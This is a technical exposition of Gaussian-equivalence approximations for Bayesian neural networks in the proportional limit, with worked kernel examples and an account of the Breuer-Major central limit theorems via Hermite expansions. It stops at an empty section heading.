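# Gaussian equivalence for deep non-linear networks and the Breuer-Major theorems

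## Wide neural networks, Gaussian processes and the proportional limit

A Bayesian neural network treats its weights as random variables. The weights start with a prior distribution, usually Gaussian, which Bayes' rule turns into a posterior distribution that gives more probability to weights that fit the training examples. Researchers have known since the 1990s that if the hidden layer is very wide and the training set stays small, the random function the network computes is a Gaussian process, meaning that its values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. Prediction then takes a few lines of linear algebra.

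Practical networks often train on more examples than they have units in a layer, and in that regime the equivalence between wide networks and Gaussian processes fails. Gaussian equivalence is a way to recover a solvable theory. It replaces certain weighted sums of hidden-unit outputs with Gaussian variables that have the same covariance, then integrates out the weights, which leaves a function of a few numbers. Pacelli, Ariosto and colleagues (2022) built a theory of this kind for non-linear networks in *A statistical mechanics framework for Bayesian deep neural networks*. They justify the replacement informally with the Breuer-Major theorems, which are central limit theorems for sums of non-linear functions of correlated Gaussian variables. Breuer and Major published the first of these in 1983.

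### The network, its prior and its posterior

A fully connected network takes an input x, a list of N0 numbers, and passes it through L hidden layers of N units each. Unit i of the first layer receives the pre-activation

hᵢ(x) = (1/√N0) Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ xⱼ

and emits the activation σ(hᵢ(x)). Here σ is a fixed non-linear function, such as the error function erf or the rectified linear unit, ReLU(h) = max(h, 0). Each later layer does the same with the activations of the layer below in place of the inputs, and with 1/√N in place of 1/√N0. The output is a single number,

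f(x) = (1/√N) Σᵢ vᵢ σ(hᵢ(x)),

where the hᵢ are now the pre-activations of the last hidden layer and the vᵢ are the readout weights. The formulas leave out biases (constants added to each pre-activation), at no real cost: a bias acts like a weight on one extra input that always equals one.

Under the prior, all weights are independent Gaussian variables with mean zero and variance 1/λ, so λ is the weight precision. The training set consists of P inputs x_μ with labels y_μ, and the loss is the squared error

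E(θ) = ½ Σ_μ (y_μ − f(x_μ))²,

where θ stands for all the weights together. The posterior density is the prior density p(θ) times e^(−βE(θ)), divided by the constant that makes it integrate to one. That constant is the partition function, a term from statistical physics:

Z = ∫ dθ p(θ) e^(−βE(θ)).

The temperature T = 1/β is the variance of the Gaussian noise that the model assumes on each label, and it sets how loosely the posterior fits the labels. As T goes to zero, the posterior concentrates on weights that fit the training set exactly.

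Z normalises the posterior and can also be used to find the training and test errors. The training error, which is (y_μ − f(x_μ))² averaged over the posterior and the P examples, equals −(2/P) times the derivative of log Z with respect to β. The test error is the posterior average of (y₀ − f(x₀))² at a new input x₀ with label y₀, and it can be found in a similar way after adding a term to the exponent that couples to the new output. Z is hard to compute because the integral runs over every weight, and a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units that reads images of 28 × 28 pixels already has 785,000 weights.

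### Infinite width with a fixed training set

Take one hidden layer first. A unit's pre-activation is a weighted sum of Gaussian weights, so the P pre-activations that one unit produces on the training inputs are exactly jointly Gaussian. Their covariance is the input covariance

C_μν = x_μ·x_ν/(λN0).

Different units have independent weights and are therefore independent copies of one another. The output is a sum of N independent, identically distributed terms vᵢσ(hᵢ), each with mean zero, divided by √N. If P stays fixed while N goes to infinity, the multivariate central limit theorem applies, and the outputs on the training set become jointly Gaussian with mean zero and covariance

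K_μν = (1/λ) E[σ(h_μ) σ(h_ν)].

Here (h_μ, h_ν) is a pair of Gaussian variables whose variances and covariance come from C. The matrix K is the infinite-width kernel, also called the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP) kernel. Each entry requires only a two-dimensional integral, so K is an explicit function of C, written K(C). Radford Neal found this argument in the mid-1990s.

For deeper networks Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, proceed by induction. Given the activations in one layer, the pre-activations of the next are exactly Gaussian at any width, and their covariance is the empirical kernel (1/λN) Σᵢ σ(hᵢ(x_μ)) σ(hᵢ(x_ν)). This average over units changes from one draw of the weights to the next, with a variance that shrinks like 1/N. At infinite width it equals its expectation, which gives the recursion

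K⁽⁰⁾ = C,  K⁽ℓ⁾ = K(K⁽ℓ⁻¹⁾),

and the covariance of the outputs is K⁽ᴸ⁾.

Lee and colleagues take the layer widths to infinity one after another. The proof in *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (2018) covers widths that grow at the same time, and later theorems give rates of convergence. Giovagnini, Kotitsas and Romito (2026), in *Universality in Deep Neural Networks*, bound the distance between the output at a given input and its Gaussian limit by a constant times the sum of 1/√N over the hidden layers. Their bound holds even for non-Gaussian weights after the first layer, provided that the biases are Gaussian and σ and its first three derivatives are bounded. *Wide neural networks with general weights* (2026) gives bounds for the outputs at a finite set of inputs jointly.

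For some activation functions the integral in K has a closed form. Williams, in *Computing with infinite networks*, found the one for erf:

K_μν = (2/πλ) arcsin[ 2C_μν / √((1 + 2C_μμ)(1 + 2C_νν)) ].

For ReLU, with ρ = C_μν/√(C_μμ C_νν) the correlation of the two pre-activations, the kernel is

K_μν = (1/2πλ) √(C_μμ C_νν) [ √(1 − ρ²) + ρ(π − arccos ρ) ].

For example, let λ = 1 and take two inputs with C₁₁ = C₂₂ = 1 and C₁₂ = 0.5. For erf, the argument of the arcsine is 2(0.5)/√(3·3) = 1/3, so K₁₂ = (2/π)(0.340) = 0.216. The diagonal entries are (2/π) arcsin(2/3) = 0.465. The outputs therefore have correlation 0.466, slightly below the inputs' 0.5. Applying the formula again to these values gives the kernel of a network with two hidden layers, which is 0.144 off the diagonal and 0.320 on it, with correlation 0.450. For ReLU, K₁₂ = 0.304 and K₁₁ = 0.5, so the correlation rises from 0.5 to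 0.609.

All this concerns the prior. Hron, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *Exact posterior distributions of wide Bayesian neural networks*, proved that for a fixed dataset the posterior over functions converges as well, to the posterior of the limiting Gaussian process. They also drew exact posterior samples from erf networks with three hidden layers, on a small dataset, and watched the mean and covariance approach the predicted ones as the width rose from 1 to 1,000. The prediction at a new input x₀ is thus Gaussian, with

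mean Γ = kᵀ(K + T·I)⁻¹y and variance k₀ − kᵀ(K + T·I)⁻¹k.

Here y is the vector of labels, I the identity matrix, k the vector of kernel values between x₀ and the training inputs, and k₀ the kernel value of x₀ with itself. The test error is the squared bias (y₀ − Γ)² plus this variance. In the erf example with one hidden layer, suppose the training set contains only the first input, with label 1, and T = 0. The mean at the second input is then 0.216/0.465 = 0.466, and the variance is 0.364. If the true label there is also 1, the expected test error is 0.285 + 0.364 = 0.649.

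### What a fixed kernel leaves out

These formulas do not depend on the width N, and the labels enter them only linearly, through Γ. The kernel depends on the inputs, σ, λ and the depth, and training does not change it. This limit therefore has no feature learning, meaning that the hidden layers' representation of the inputs does not change in response to the labels. Lee and colleagues describe the limit as regression with fixed basis functions. Hron and colleagues reach a matching result for the weights. When the factor 1/√N is written outside the weights, as above, the posterior of any particular hidden or readout weight converges to its prior. They warn that this implies little about any given finite network.

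The fixed kernel can still predict well. With 45,000 training images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the best ReLU kernel of Lee and colleagues classified 55.7% of test images correctly, against 53.1% for the best fully connected ReLU network that they trained by gradient descent. But a theory without N cannot predict whether a narrower network would do better or worse on a given dataset, and finite networks do differ from the limit. In another infinite-width limit, where the output shrinks further as the network widens, the hidden representation does adapt to the labels. But that limit changes the model and leaves open what finite width does in the standard scaling used here.

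### The proportional limit

Pacelli and colleagues send the number of training examples P and the layer width N to infinity together, with the load α = P/N and the depth L fixed. The infinite-width theory is the case α = 0. A network with 1,000 units per layer and 1,000 training examples has α = 1.

The central limit argument no longer applies, because it treats the outputs as a vector of fixed dimension P, and P now grows as fast as the number of terms in the sum. The empirical kernel of a single hidden layer is a sum of N rank-one matrices, so its rank is at most N. At α = 2, at least half of its P eigenvalues are therefore zero, while the infinite-width kernel K usually has no zero eigenvalues. Each entry of the empirical kernel is still within about 1/√N of the corresponding entry of K, but these small errors add up over P² entries. The eigenvalues also differ when α is below 1. In the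 simplest case, where the activations are independent standard Gaussian variables and K is the identity, random-matrix theory puts the eigenvalues of the empirical kernel at α = 1/4 between 0.25 and 2.25, while those of K are all 1. This spread disappears if N goes to infinity first with P fixed, so the order of the two limits matters.

A theory of this limit should predict the training and test errors for a particular dataset, with its actual images and labels rather than an average over random data, given N, L, λ, T and σ. As α goes to zero, both errors should return to their Gaussian-process values. In *Predictive power of a Bayesian effective action*, Baglioni, Pacelli and colleagues (2024) give an answer for one hidden layer. They acknowledge that the equivalence with a kernel method is a theorem at infinite width, but that they lack a comparably rigorous treatment at finite load. Much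 of the evidence for their answer therefore comes from comparison with sampled networks.

### Delta functions, order parameters and stationary points

The calculations rest on three devices from statistical physics. One is the Fourier representation of the delta function. The delta function δ(a) is a density concentrated entirely at a = 0, and it can be written as

δ(a) = (1/2π) ∫ dt e^(ita).

Inserting one such factor per training example lets a free variable f_μ stand in for the network's output on example μ, at the price of one dual variable t_μ. The weights then appear only inside an average over the prior, φ(t) = E[exp(−i Σ_μ t_μ f(x_μ))], and the partition function becomes

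Z = ∫ Π_μ (df_μ dt_μ/2π) exp[ −(β/2) Σ_μ (y_μ − f_μ)² + i Σ_μ t_μ f_μ ] φ(t).

Baglioni, Keup and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks*, observe that the whole difficulty of the learning problem now sits in φ. At infinite width φ(t) = exp(−½ tᵀKt), every integral is Gaussian, and

log Z = −½ log det(I + βK) − ½ yᵀ(K + T·I)⁻¹y.

Differentiating with respect to β gives the training error, (T²/P)|(K + T·I)⁻¹y|² + (T/P) Tr[K(K + T·I)⁻¹]. The first term is the misfit of the mean prediction and the second is the posterior variance. Both vanish at T = 0.

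In a network with one hidden layer of finite width, the readout weights are still Gaussian, so φ(t) is exactly the prior average of exp(−½ tᵀK̂t), where K̂ is the empirical kernel. A linear network, σ(h) = h, shows why the infinite-width formula fails here. The ratio q = tᵀK̂t / tᵀKt is then an average of N squared standard Gaussian variables, so it typically lies within √(2/N) of 1. Let N = P = 1,000 and choose t so that tᵀKt = 1,000, a natural size for a vector with 1,000 entries. The infinite-width formula gives φ = e^(−500), but the exact value is 2^(−500), or about e^(−347). The two differ because q fluctuates by about 4.5%, which moves the exponent by about 22 in either direction, and the average of an exponential that varies this much is far from the exponential of the average.

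The ratio q is an order parameter, a single number that summarises many variables, as the magnetisation of a magnet summarises its atoms. The 1,000 hidden units affect φ(t) only through q. Theorists introduce order parameters into an integral with further delta functions, each of which adds its own conjugate variable.

What remains is an integral over few variables with N in the exponent, and the stationary-point method evaluates it. For large N the density of q behaves like exp[−(N/2)(q − 1 − ln q)]. Multiplying by e^(−Nq/2), the quantity to average, gives

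φ ≈ ∫ dq e^(−N S(q)), S(q) = ½(2q − 1 − ln q).

The region near the minimum of S dominates the integral, so to leading order the integral is e^(−N S) evaluated where the derivative of S vanishes. This happens at q = ½, where S = ½ ln 2, and N = 1,000 gives e^(−347) again. Hidden layers with q near ½ dominate the average even though they are extremely rare under the prior. If P were fixed, tᵀKt would stay of order one, the stationary point would be at q = 1, and the infinite-width formula would be correct.

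In the full theory, S also depends on the dataset, and physicists call it the effective action. Some of the conjugate variables run along the imaginary axis, so the stationary point of S is generally a saddle, not a minimum. For a non-linear σ, the ratio q no longer has the simple distribution that made this example solvable, so the calculation needs a substitute from Gaussian equivalence.

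## Replacing the projected activations of one hidden layer by a Gaussian variable

Pacelli and colleagues do the calculation exactly for as long as a non-linear σ allows. With one hidden layer, they then need to approximate only the distribution of a single number.

### From the weights to one number per unit

The trouble with Z is that the first-layer weights W sit inside σ while the readout weights v multiply the result. Delta functions separate them. One set, already in place, lets f_μ stand in for the output on example μ. A second set gives every pre-activation a variable of its own, with one factor for each unit i and each example μ:

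1 = ∫ dh_iμ δ( h_iμ − (1/√N0) Σ_j W_ij x_μj ).

Writing each factor in Fourier form introduces another conjugate variable h̄_iμ. The weights then no longer appear inside σ. Each weight enters the exponent only through its quadratic prior and linear terms, so all the weight integrals are Gaussian and can be computed exactly.

Integrating out the readout weight of unit i leaves the factor

exp[ −(1/2λN) ( Σ_μ t_μ σ(h_iμ) )² ].

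Integrating out the first-layer weights of the same unit leaves exp(−½ h̄ᵀCh̄), and integrating over h̄ then gives a Gaussian density with covariance C for the unit's P pre-activations. That density contains the inverse of C, which does not exist when there are more training examples than input dimensions, for instance 1,000 images of 784 pixels. Adding a small multiple of the identity makes C invertible, and the final formula does not depend on this added term.

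Nothing in the remaining expression couples one unit to another, so the integrand is a product of N identical factors. Each factor involves the unit's activations only through the projected activation

u = (1/√(λN)) Σ_μ t_μ σ(h_μ),

which is the unit's vector of P activations projected onto the dual vector t. The result is

φ(t) = ( E[ e^(−u²/2) ] )^N,

where the average runs over Gaussian pre-activations with covariance C. This holds for any σ and at any N and P. In the network with 1,000 units and 784 inputs, an integral over 785,000 weights has become an integral over 2P variables f_μ and t_μ, plus the problem of finding the distribution of u for each t.

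For real t, the infinite-width expression exp(−½ tᵀKt) never exceeds the true φ(t), whatever the activation function. This follows from the exact formula because the exponential is convex, so the average of e^(−u²/2) is at least e^(−E[u²]/2). Equality holds only if u² takes the same value for every draw of the weights.

### The Gaussian step

For a general σ the distribution of u has no closed form, but its first two moments are easy. Suppose that σ averages to zero over a centred Gaussian variable, as every odd function does, erf among them. Then u has mean zero and variance

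V = (1/λN) Σ_μν t_μ t_ν E[σ(h_μ)σ(h_ν)] = tᵀKt/N.

The theory's only approximation is to treat u as Gaussian with this variance, u ~ N(0, V). This is plausible because u is a sum over P training examples. If P is large, no single term dominates, and the terms are only weakly correlated, then a central limit theorem should apply. The Breuer-Major theorems give conditions under which one does.

The average over u is now elementary:

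E[e^(−u²/2)] = ∫ du/√(2πV) · exp( −u²/2 − u²/(2V) ) = (1+V)^(−1/2),

and the N units together give

φ(t) ≈ (1+V)^(−N/2).

Pacelli (2023) repeats the derivation in *A data-agnostic statistical mechanics approach for studying deep neural networks*. Both versions give the power of the u-integral as N/2 instead of N, but the final factor is correct.

Convergence of u to a Gaussian in distribution is a weak property, but it is enough to make the average of e^(−u²/2) converge, because this function is bounded and continuous. Raising the average to the power N magnifies the remaining error. However, log φ is N times the logarithm of the average, so its error is small compared with N and doesn't matter at leading order, since the stationary-point method keeps only terms of order N. This argument applies to one sequence of dual vectors at a time, whereas the integral for Z runs over all of them.

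For a linear network the step is exact, because a weighted sum of jointly Gaussian pre-activations is Gaussian for any C and any P. The factor then agrees with the earlier example, where φ was 2^(−500) and the ratio q = tᵀK̂t/tᵀKt settled at ½. Integrating over u for a single unit gives the same ratio, because the weight e^(−u²/2) is larger for small projected activations and reduces the variance of u from V to V/(1+V). Hence q = 1/(1+V), which is ½ at V = 1.

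The table compares the new factor with the infinite-width form, exp(−NV/2), for N = 1,000.

| V | log of (1+V)^(−N/2) | log of exp(−NV/2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −4.98 | −5 |
| 0.1 | −47.7 | −50 |
| 1 | −347 | −500 |

The relevant row depends on the number of training examples, P. At zero temperature, the infinite-width φ, as a function of t, has the shape of a Gaussian density with covariance K⁻¹. Under this density tᵀKt is close to P, so V is close to the load α, and the rows correspond to about 10, 100 and 1,000 training examples. For small V the two logarithms differ by about NV²/4, or P²/(4N). The infinite-width form is therefore accurate to within a small constant factor only while P² is well below N, which for 1,000 units means a few dozen examples.

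Pacelli and colleagues conjecture that their result for one hidden layer is exact in the proportional limit, because the Gaussian replacement is the only substantial approximation in its derivation. Later papers with some of the same authors are more cautious about this step. Baglioni and colleagues call its justification by Breuer-Major theorems informal, and Bassetti, Gherardi and colleagues (2024), in *Feature learning in finite-width Bayesian deep linear networks with multiple outputs*, call it heuristic.

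### One weighted sum, not the whole activation vector

The Gaussian approximation applies to one weighted sum of P activations, for the dual vectors t that matter in the integral. The individual activations do not become Gaussian, since the output of an erf unit, for example, stays between −1 and 1 at any width and for any amount of data.

The claim cannot hold for every t, because a vector whose weighted sums are all Gaussian is itself Gaussian, and the vector of activations is not. The clearest exceptions, which Pacelli and colleagues mention, are dual vectors concentrated on one example, such as t proportional to (1, 0, …, 0). Then u is a multiple of σ(h₁), so there is no averaging over examples. If σ is the sign function, u² equals V for every draw of the weights, and φ is exactly exp(−NV/2), which is the infinite-width formula. At V = 1 and N = 1000, the Gaussian replacement gives e^(−347)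 instead of the correct e^(−500).

In an erf network, the Gaussian replacement quickly becomes more accurate as t spreads over more training examples. If the training inputs are orthogonal to one another and C_μμ = ½, the activation erf(h) is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and u is a sum of independent uniform variables. In this case, with N = 1,000 and V = 1, the Gaussian value of log φ is −346.6. The actual value is −410 when all of t is on one example, −368 when t has equal weight on two examples, and about −350 when it has equal weight on ten. With equal weight on 1,000 examples, it is within 0.04 of the Gaussian value.

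Training inputs are not usually orthogonal, and correlated inputs give correlated terms in the sum. Pacelli and colleagues work out one such case without the Breuer-Major theorem, for the activation function σ(h) = h + a(h² − 1) and inputs scaled so that C_μμ = 1. Here the characteristic function of u has a closed form. An equivalent check is on the fourth moment of u, which for a Gaussian variable is 3V². With all entries of t equal to one, the variance of the unscaled sum Σ_μ σ(h_μ) is

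2a² Tr C² + 1ᵀC1,

where 1 is the vector of ones, and its fourth moment exceeds the Gaussian value by

48a⁴ Tr C⁴ + 48a² 1ᵀC³1.

If the inputs are independent Gaussian vectors and P grows in proportion to N0, these four sums are of order P. The excess is of order P and the squared variance is of order P², so the relative excess falls like 1/P. In the simplest case, a = 1 and C equal to the identity, it is 10.7/P, or about 0.011 for 1,000 examples. "Gaussian equivalence for deep non-linear networks and the Breuer-Major theorems" states that the same 1/P decay is expected for any t whose entries are all of order one.

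The argument still assumes that the exceptional dual vectors contribute negligibly to Z, which Pacelli and colleagues state but do not prove. The assumption is somewhat plausible because vectors concentrated on a few examples fill a tiny part of a P-dimensional space, but a small volume does not guarantee a negligible contribution when the integrand varies by factors like e^(150). The labels also affect which t matter, through the oscillating factor that multiplies φ. Baglioni and colleagues, who work with a closely related assumption, report that for some dual vectors the fluctuations of tᵀK̂t depart from the assumed law at leading order.

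A separate complication arises when σ has a non-zero mean, as ReLU does. The projected activation then has mean M = Σ_μ t_μ m_μ/√(λN), with m_μ = E[σ(h_μ)]. If V_c is the variance of u about this mean, the Gaussian integral gives

φ(t) ≈ (1+V_c)^(−N/2) · exp[ −NM²/(2(1+V_c)) ].

Pacelli and colleagues concluded that ReLU networks need a modified theory, with an extra matrix built from the means m_μ. Baglioni and colleagues (2026) argue that the modification disappears in the proportional limit. A non-zero mean gives K one eigenvalue of order P, whose eigenvector points nearly along m. Dual vectors with a large component along m therefore contribute almost nothing, and for the others NM² is of order one while NV_c is of order P. The extra factor then does not change log φ at leading order, so the simple form (1+V)^(−N/2), with V = tᵀKt/N, also works for ReLU. Their argument requires a number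 of eigenvalues proportional to P to lie above the temperature. In numerical tests, they found small differences between the two versions only at around P = 50.

### Where Student's t-distribution comes in

Pacelli and colleagues connect the factor (1+V)^(−N/2) with Student's t processes, a family of random functions with heavier tails than Gaussian processes. The connection holds, but it is easy to apply to the wrong variables.

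Student's t-distribution in P dimensions, with ν degrees of freedom and scale matrix Σ, has a density proportional to

(1 + tᵀΣ⁻¹t/ν)^(−(ν+P)/2).

Setting ν = N − P and Σ = K⁻¹·N/(N − P) turns this into (1 + tᵀKt/N)^(−N/2), which is the factor above. So φ has a Student's t shape as a function of the dual variables t, as Pacelli and colleagues describe it. This requires N > P, because when the training set is at least as large as the layer, the factor has an infinite integral and is not proportional to any probability density. Even for N > P, the dual variables have no true probability distribution in the posterior, since the full integrand also contains an oscillating factor that depends on the labels.

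The outputs f follow a different law. Because φ is their characteristic function, one can read the law off by writing the factor as an average,

(1 + tᵀKt/N)^(−N/2) = E_q[ exp(−½ q tᵀKt) ],

where q follows a gamma distribution with mean 1 and variance 2/N, the same law as the average of N squared standard Gaussian variables. Given q, the outputs are jointly Gaussian with covariance qK. The prior over outputs is thus a mixture of Gaussians that differ only in overall scale. Bassetti and colleagues prove this exactly, at finite N and P, for linear networks with one hidden layer. For non-linear networks Baglioni and colleagues reach the same factor by a different route, assuming that the kernel K̂ fluctuates like that of a linear network, so that q again multiplies K.

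The random scale q has little effect on the distribution of any single output. With N = 1,000 units, the fourth moment of one output exceeds its Gaussian value by a fraction 2/N, or 0.2%. But all P outputs share the same q, so its effect is easier to detect in their joint distribution. With P = 1,000, the average fᵀK⁻¹f/P has a standard deviation of about 0.045 for a Gaussian process and 0.063 for the mixture with N = 1,000. The correction therefore matters when P grows with N and vanishes as N grows with P fixed. Pacelli and colleagues argue heuristically that when N and P are of the same order, the empirical covariance of the outputs must replace the true one.

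In a remark on the case of one hidden layer, Bassetti and colleagues call the law of the outputs a multivariate Student's t-distribution. The name does not fit, because their variance is gamma-distributed and a Student's t law needs an inverse-gamma variance. The two laws are closely related, since the Fourier transform exchanges their forms. The density of Student's t is a simple power and its characteristic function involves a Macdonald function (a type of Bessel function), while the reverse holds for the network's outputs. The tails also differ, falling off as a power for Student's t and exponentially for the gamma mixture.

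*Scale Mixtures of Neural Network Gaussian Processes* (2021) proves that a network converges to a Student's t process as its width goes to infinity if the variance of the last layer's weights is itself random, with an inverse-gamma distribution. The random scale is part of this prior and so remains at infinite width, whereas in the standard network it arises only because the width is finite.

### Three results under the name "Gaussian equivalence"

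The literature uses "Gaussian equivalence" for at least three different statements, which differ in what is random and in which sum the central limit theorem applies to.

| | Fixed | Random | Sum that becomes Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected activations | training inputs, dual vector t | first-layer weights | over P training examples, within one unit |
| Random features | first-layer weights | inputs | over N units, for one input |
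| Infinite-width limit | a finite or bounded set of inputs | all weights | over N units or channels, for each input |

The statement derived above about projected activations is distinctive because its sum has one term per training example, so it is uninformative for a small dataset, however wide the network. It does not involve averaging over the dataset, so the resulting theory can make predictions for a particular set of images.

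The older, random-feature version fixes the first-layer weights and draws the inputs from a probability distribution. It replaces the N activations on a random input with N Gaussian variables of matching mean and covariance, then computes the error of a model that trains only the readout weights. *Precise asymptotic analysis of Sobolev training for random feature models* (2025) describes the proofs as decorrelating one unit's activation from all the others to establish a central limit theorem. Its literature survey lists proofs for fixed features, and says that others have argued for the extension to networks with trainable interior weights, using a Breuer-Major theorem. A proof of the random-feature statement does not carry over to the projected activations, because it averages over inputs that the Bayesian calculation holds fixed.

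Recent papers also use "Gaussian equivalence" for the convergence of wide networks to Gaussian processes in the infinite-width limit. Bassetti and De Palma (2026), in *Gaussian equivalence for CNN with non-Gaussian weights*, proved a version for convolutional networks, in which each unit depends on only a patch of the input and units in the same channel share weights. The weights can be non-Gaussian, but they must be independent, have mean zero and be identically distributed within each layer. Only finitely many of their moments need to be finite. As the number of channels in each hidden layer goes to infinity, the pre-activations from the second layer on converge to a Gaussian process with independent channels. Non-Gaussian weights leave the first layer's pre-activations non-Gaussian because these sum over only the input's few channels.

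For any finite set of inputs, the theorem requires only that the last layer's weights have slightly more than two finite moments, though lower layers may need more if the activation function grows faster than linearly. For the whole random function to converge over a closed and bounded set of inputs, the theorem requires more finite moments than there are numbers in an input, which is 3,072 for a 32 × 32 colour image. In both cases the set of inputs stays fixed as the network widens. Applied to a training set, the theorem therefore yields the factor exp(−½ tᵀKt), which is the limit of (1+V)^(−N/2) as N goes to infinity at fixed P.

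Treating a network's outputs as Gaussian from the start gives the same infinite-width factor at any load. Replacing u with a Gaussian variable avoids this because it applies the approximation inside each unit, before the average over units, and so keeps the fluctuations of the scale q. The variance V still depends on all P dual variables. Inserting one more delta function makes V an order parameter, and the remaining integrals over f and t become Gaussian.

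## The Breuer-Major theorems

The ordinary central limit theorem concerns independent summands. The terms of the projected activation u are dependent, because one unit's pre-activations on different training inputs are correlated. But the pre-activations are exactly Gaussian, and probabilists know fairly precisely when a sum of functions of correlated Gaussian variables becomes Gaussian.

Let x₁, x₂, … be jointly Gaussian variables with mean zero and variance one. Suppose for now that the sequence is stationary, meaning that the correlation of x_j and x_k depends only on their distance, E[x_j x_k] = C(j − k). Let F be a function for which F(x₁) has mean zero and finite variance, and consider

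Yₙ = (1/√n) Σ_{k=1}^{n} F(x_k).

If the x_k are independent, Yₙ converges to a Gaussian variable with variance E[F(x₁)²]. If they are correlated, the variance of Yₙ may grow without bound, and the sum may have a non-Gaussian limit even after rescaling. The outcome depends on how fast C decays and on the Hermite expansion of F.

### Hermite polynomials and Hermite rank

The Hermite polynomials start with H₀(x) = 1 and H₁(x) = x and continue by the rule H_{q+1}(x) = xH_q(x) − qH_{q−1}(x), so H₂(x) = x² − 1 and H₃(x) = x³ − 3x. They are useful here because of how they behave on a pair of Gaussian variables. If U and V are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, variance one and correlation ρ, then

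E[H_p(U) H_q(V)] = q! ρ^q if p = q, and 0 otherwise.

Every F with mean zero and finite variance has a unique expansion

F(x) = Σ_{q≥1} a_q H_q(x), with a_q = E[F(g)H_q(g)]/q!,

where g is a standard Gaussian variable. The Hermite rank m of F is the order of the first non-zero term. Equivalently, as Bai and Taqqu (2016) note in *How the instability of ranks under long memory affects large-sample inference*, it is the smallest m ≥ 1 for which E[F(g)g^m] is not zero. The function x² − 1 has rank 2, and so does |x| − √(2/π). The cube x³ = H₃(x) + 3H₁(x) has rank 1. So does every non-constant increasing function, because E[F(g)g] is then positive.

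The expansion turns the covariance of two summands into a power series in their correlation:

E[F(x_j)F(x_k)] = Σ_{q≥m} q! a_q² C(j − k)^q.

A higher rank weakens the dependence between summands. If x_j and x_k have correlation 0.1, then F(x_j) and F(x_k) have correlation at most 0.1 when F has rank 1, at most 0.01 when it has rank 2 and at most 0.001 when it has rank 3.

### The theorem of 1983

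Breuer and Major (1983), in *Central Limit Theorems for Non-Linear Functionals of Gaussian Fields*, proved that if F has Hermite rank m and

Σ_{k∈ℤ} |C(k)|^m < ∞,

then Yₙ converges in distribution to a Gaussian variable with mean zero and variance

τ² = Σ_{q≥m} q! a_q² Σ_{k∈ℤ} C(k)^q.

Their version also covers variables indexed by a lattice of any dimension and shows that sums over disjoint blocks become independent. Sun had earlier treated the case of rank 2.

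The ordinary central limit theorem is a special case, as Nourdin (2012) explains in *Lectures on Gaussian approximations with Malliavin calculus*. Any random variable with finite variance has the same distribution as some function F of a standard Gaussian variable. If the x_k are independent, each sum over k reduces to C(0)^q = 1, so τ² is the variance of F(x₁).

The variance τ² can be zero, for example when F(x) = x and x_k = (ε_k − ε_{k−1})/√2, with independent standard Gaussian ε_k. Neighbouring x_k have correlation −½ and all others are independent, so τ² = 1 − ½ − ½ = 0. The sum of the x_k telescopes to (ε_n − ε₀)/√2 and does not grow with n. Zero variance requires negative correlations and cannot happen when F has any term of even order, because even powers of C are never negative.

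### Why it holds

The variance comes first. By the covariance formula,

E[Yₙ²] = Σ_{q≥m} q! a_q² Σ_{|r|<n} (1 − |r|/n) C(r)^q.

Correlations are at most one in absolute value, so |C(r)|^q ≤ |C(r)|^m for every q ≥ m. The condition on |C|^m therefore controls every order, and the variance converges to τ². The same bound shows that the high-order terms of F contribute little variance, uniformly in n, so it is enough to prove the theorem for polynomials.

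For F = H_q, the fourth moment of Yₙ is n⁻² times the sum of E[H_q(x_i)H_q(x_j)H_q(x_k)H_q(x_l)] over all i, j, k and l. The diagram formula expresses each expectation as a sum over diagrams. A diagram has a row of q dots for each of the four variables, and lines that join all the dots in pairs, with no line joining two dots in the same row. Each line contributes the correlation of the two variables whose rows it joins, and the diagram's term in the sum is the product of these correlations.

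In some drawings the rows split into two pairs with no line between the pairs. For each way of pairing the four rows, the sum over these drawings factorises into a product of two variances. There are three such pairings, so these drawings contribute 3τ⁴ in the limit, the fourth moment of a Gaussian variable with variance τ².

In every other drawing the lines connect all four rows. For q = 2 these drawings are the 48 closed loops through the four rows, and each contributes

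n⁻² Σ_{ijkl} C(i − j)C(j − k)C(k − l)C(l − i).

If Σ|C(k)| is finite, fixing i leaves a bounded sum over the other three indices. The total is therefore of order n, and dividing by n² makes it vanish like 1/n. If only Σ|C(k)|² is finite, the loops still vanish, possibly more slowly, by an argument using Hölder's inequality.

Breuer and Major carried out this count for all moments. Nourdin follows a shorter route, available since 2005. Nualart and Peccati proved that for sums of a single Hermite polynomial of order at least two, convergence of the variance and the fourth moment to their Gaussian values implies a Gaussian limit. Peccati and Tudor proved that sums of different orders then converge jointly to independent Gaussian variables. Adding the orders gives the theorem for polynomials.

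### One sum that becomes Gaussian and one that does not

Let F(x) = x² − 1 and C(k) = 0.5^|k|. The only non-zero coefficient is a₂ = 1, so the limiting variance is

τ² = 2 Σ_k 0.25^|k| = 2(1 + 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = 3.33,

compared with 2 for independent variables.

For this F there is also an exact description, valid for any correlations. Rotating the x_k to the eigenvectors of their n × n correlation matrix gives

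Σ_k (x_k² − 1) = Σ_i λ_i (g_i² − 1),

where the λ_i are the eigenvalues and the g_i are independent standard Gaussian variables. The sum is close to Gaussian exactly when no single eigenvalue accounts for a substantial share of Σλ_i². With C(k) = 0.5^|k| all eigenvalues lie between 1/3 and 3. For n = 1,000 the largest contributes about 0.5% of the variance. The skewness of Yₙ is then 0.15, and its fourth moment exceeds the Gaussian value 3τ⁴ by 0.039τ⁴. For 1,000 independent variables the corresponding numbers are 0.089 and 0.012, so the correlations slow the convergence without preventing it.

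Now suppose instead that every pair has the same correlation c > 0. The variables then share a common component,

x_k = √c g + √(1 − c) ε_k,

with g and all the ε_k independent and standard Gaussian. Given g, the law of large numbers applies to the ε_k, and

(1/n) Σ_k (x_k² − 1) → c(g² − 1).

The limit is a shifted and scaled chi-squared variable, which never falls below −c and has skewness 2.83. Adding more terms does not make the sum Gaussian, because every term contains the same g. One eigenvalue of the covariance matrix equals 1 + (n − 1)c, so it grows with n. For c = 0.1 and n = 1,000, it accounts for 93% of the variance.

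The same argument for a general F gives the limit Σ_q a_q c^(q/2) H_q(g). When c is small, the lowest-order term dominates, so the average is nearly Gaussian and proportional to g if F has rank 1, and nearly chi-squared if F has rank 2.

### Slowly decaying correlations

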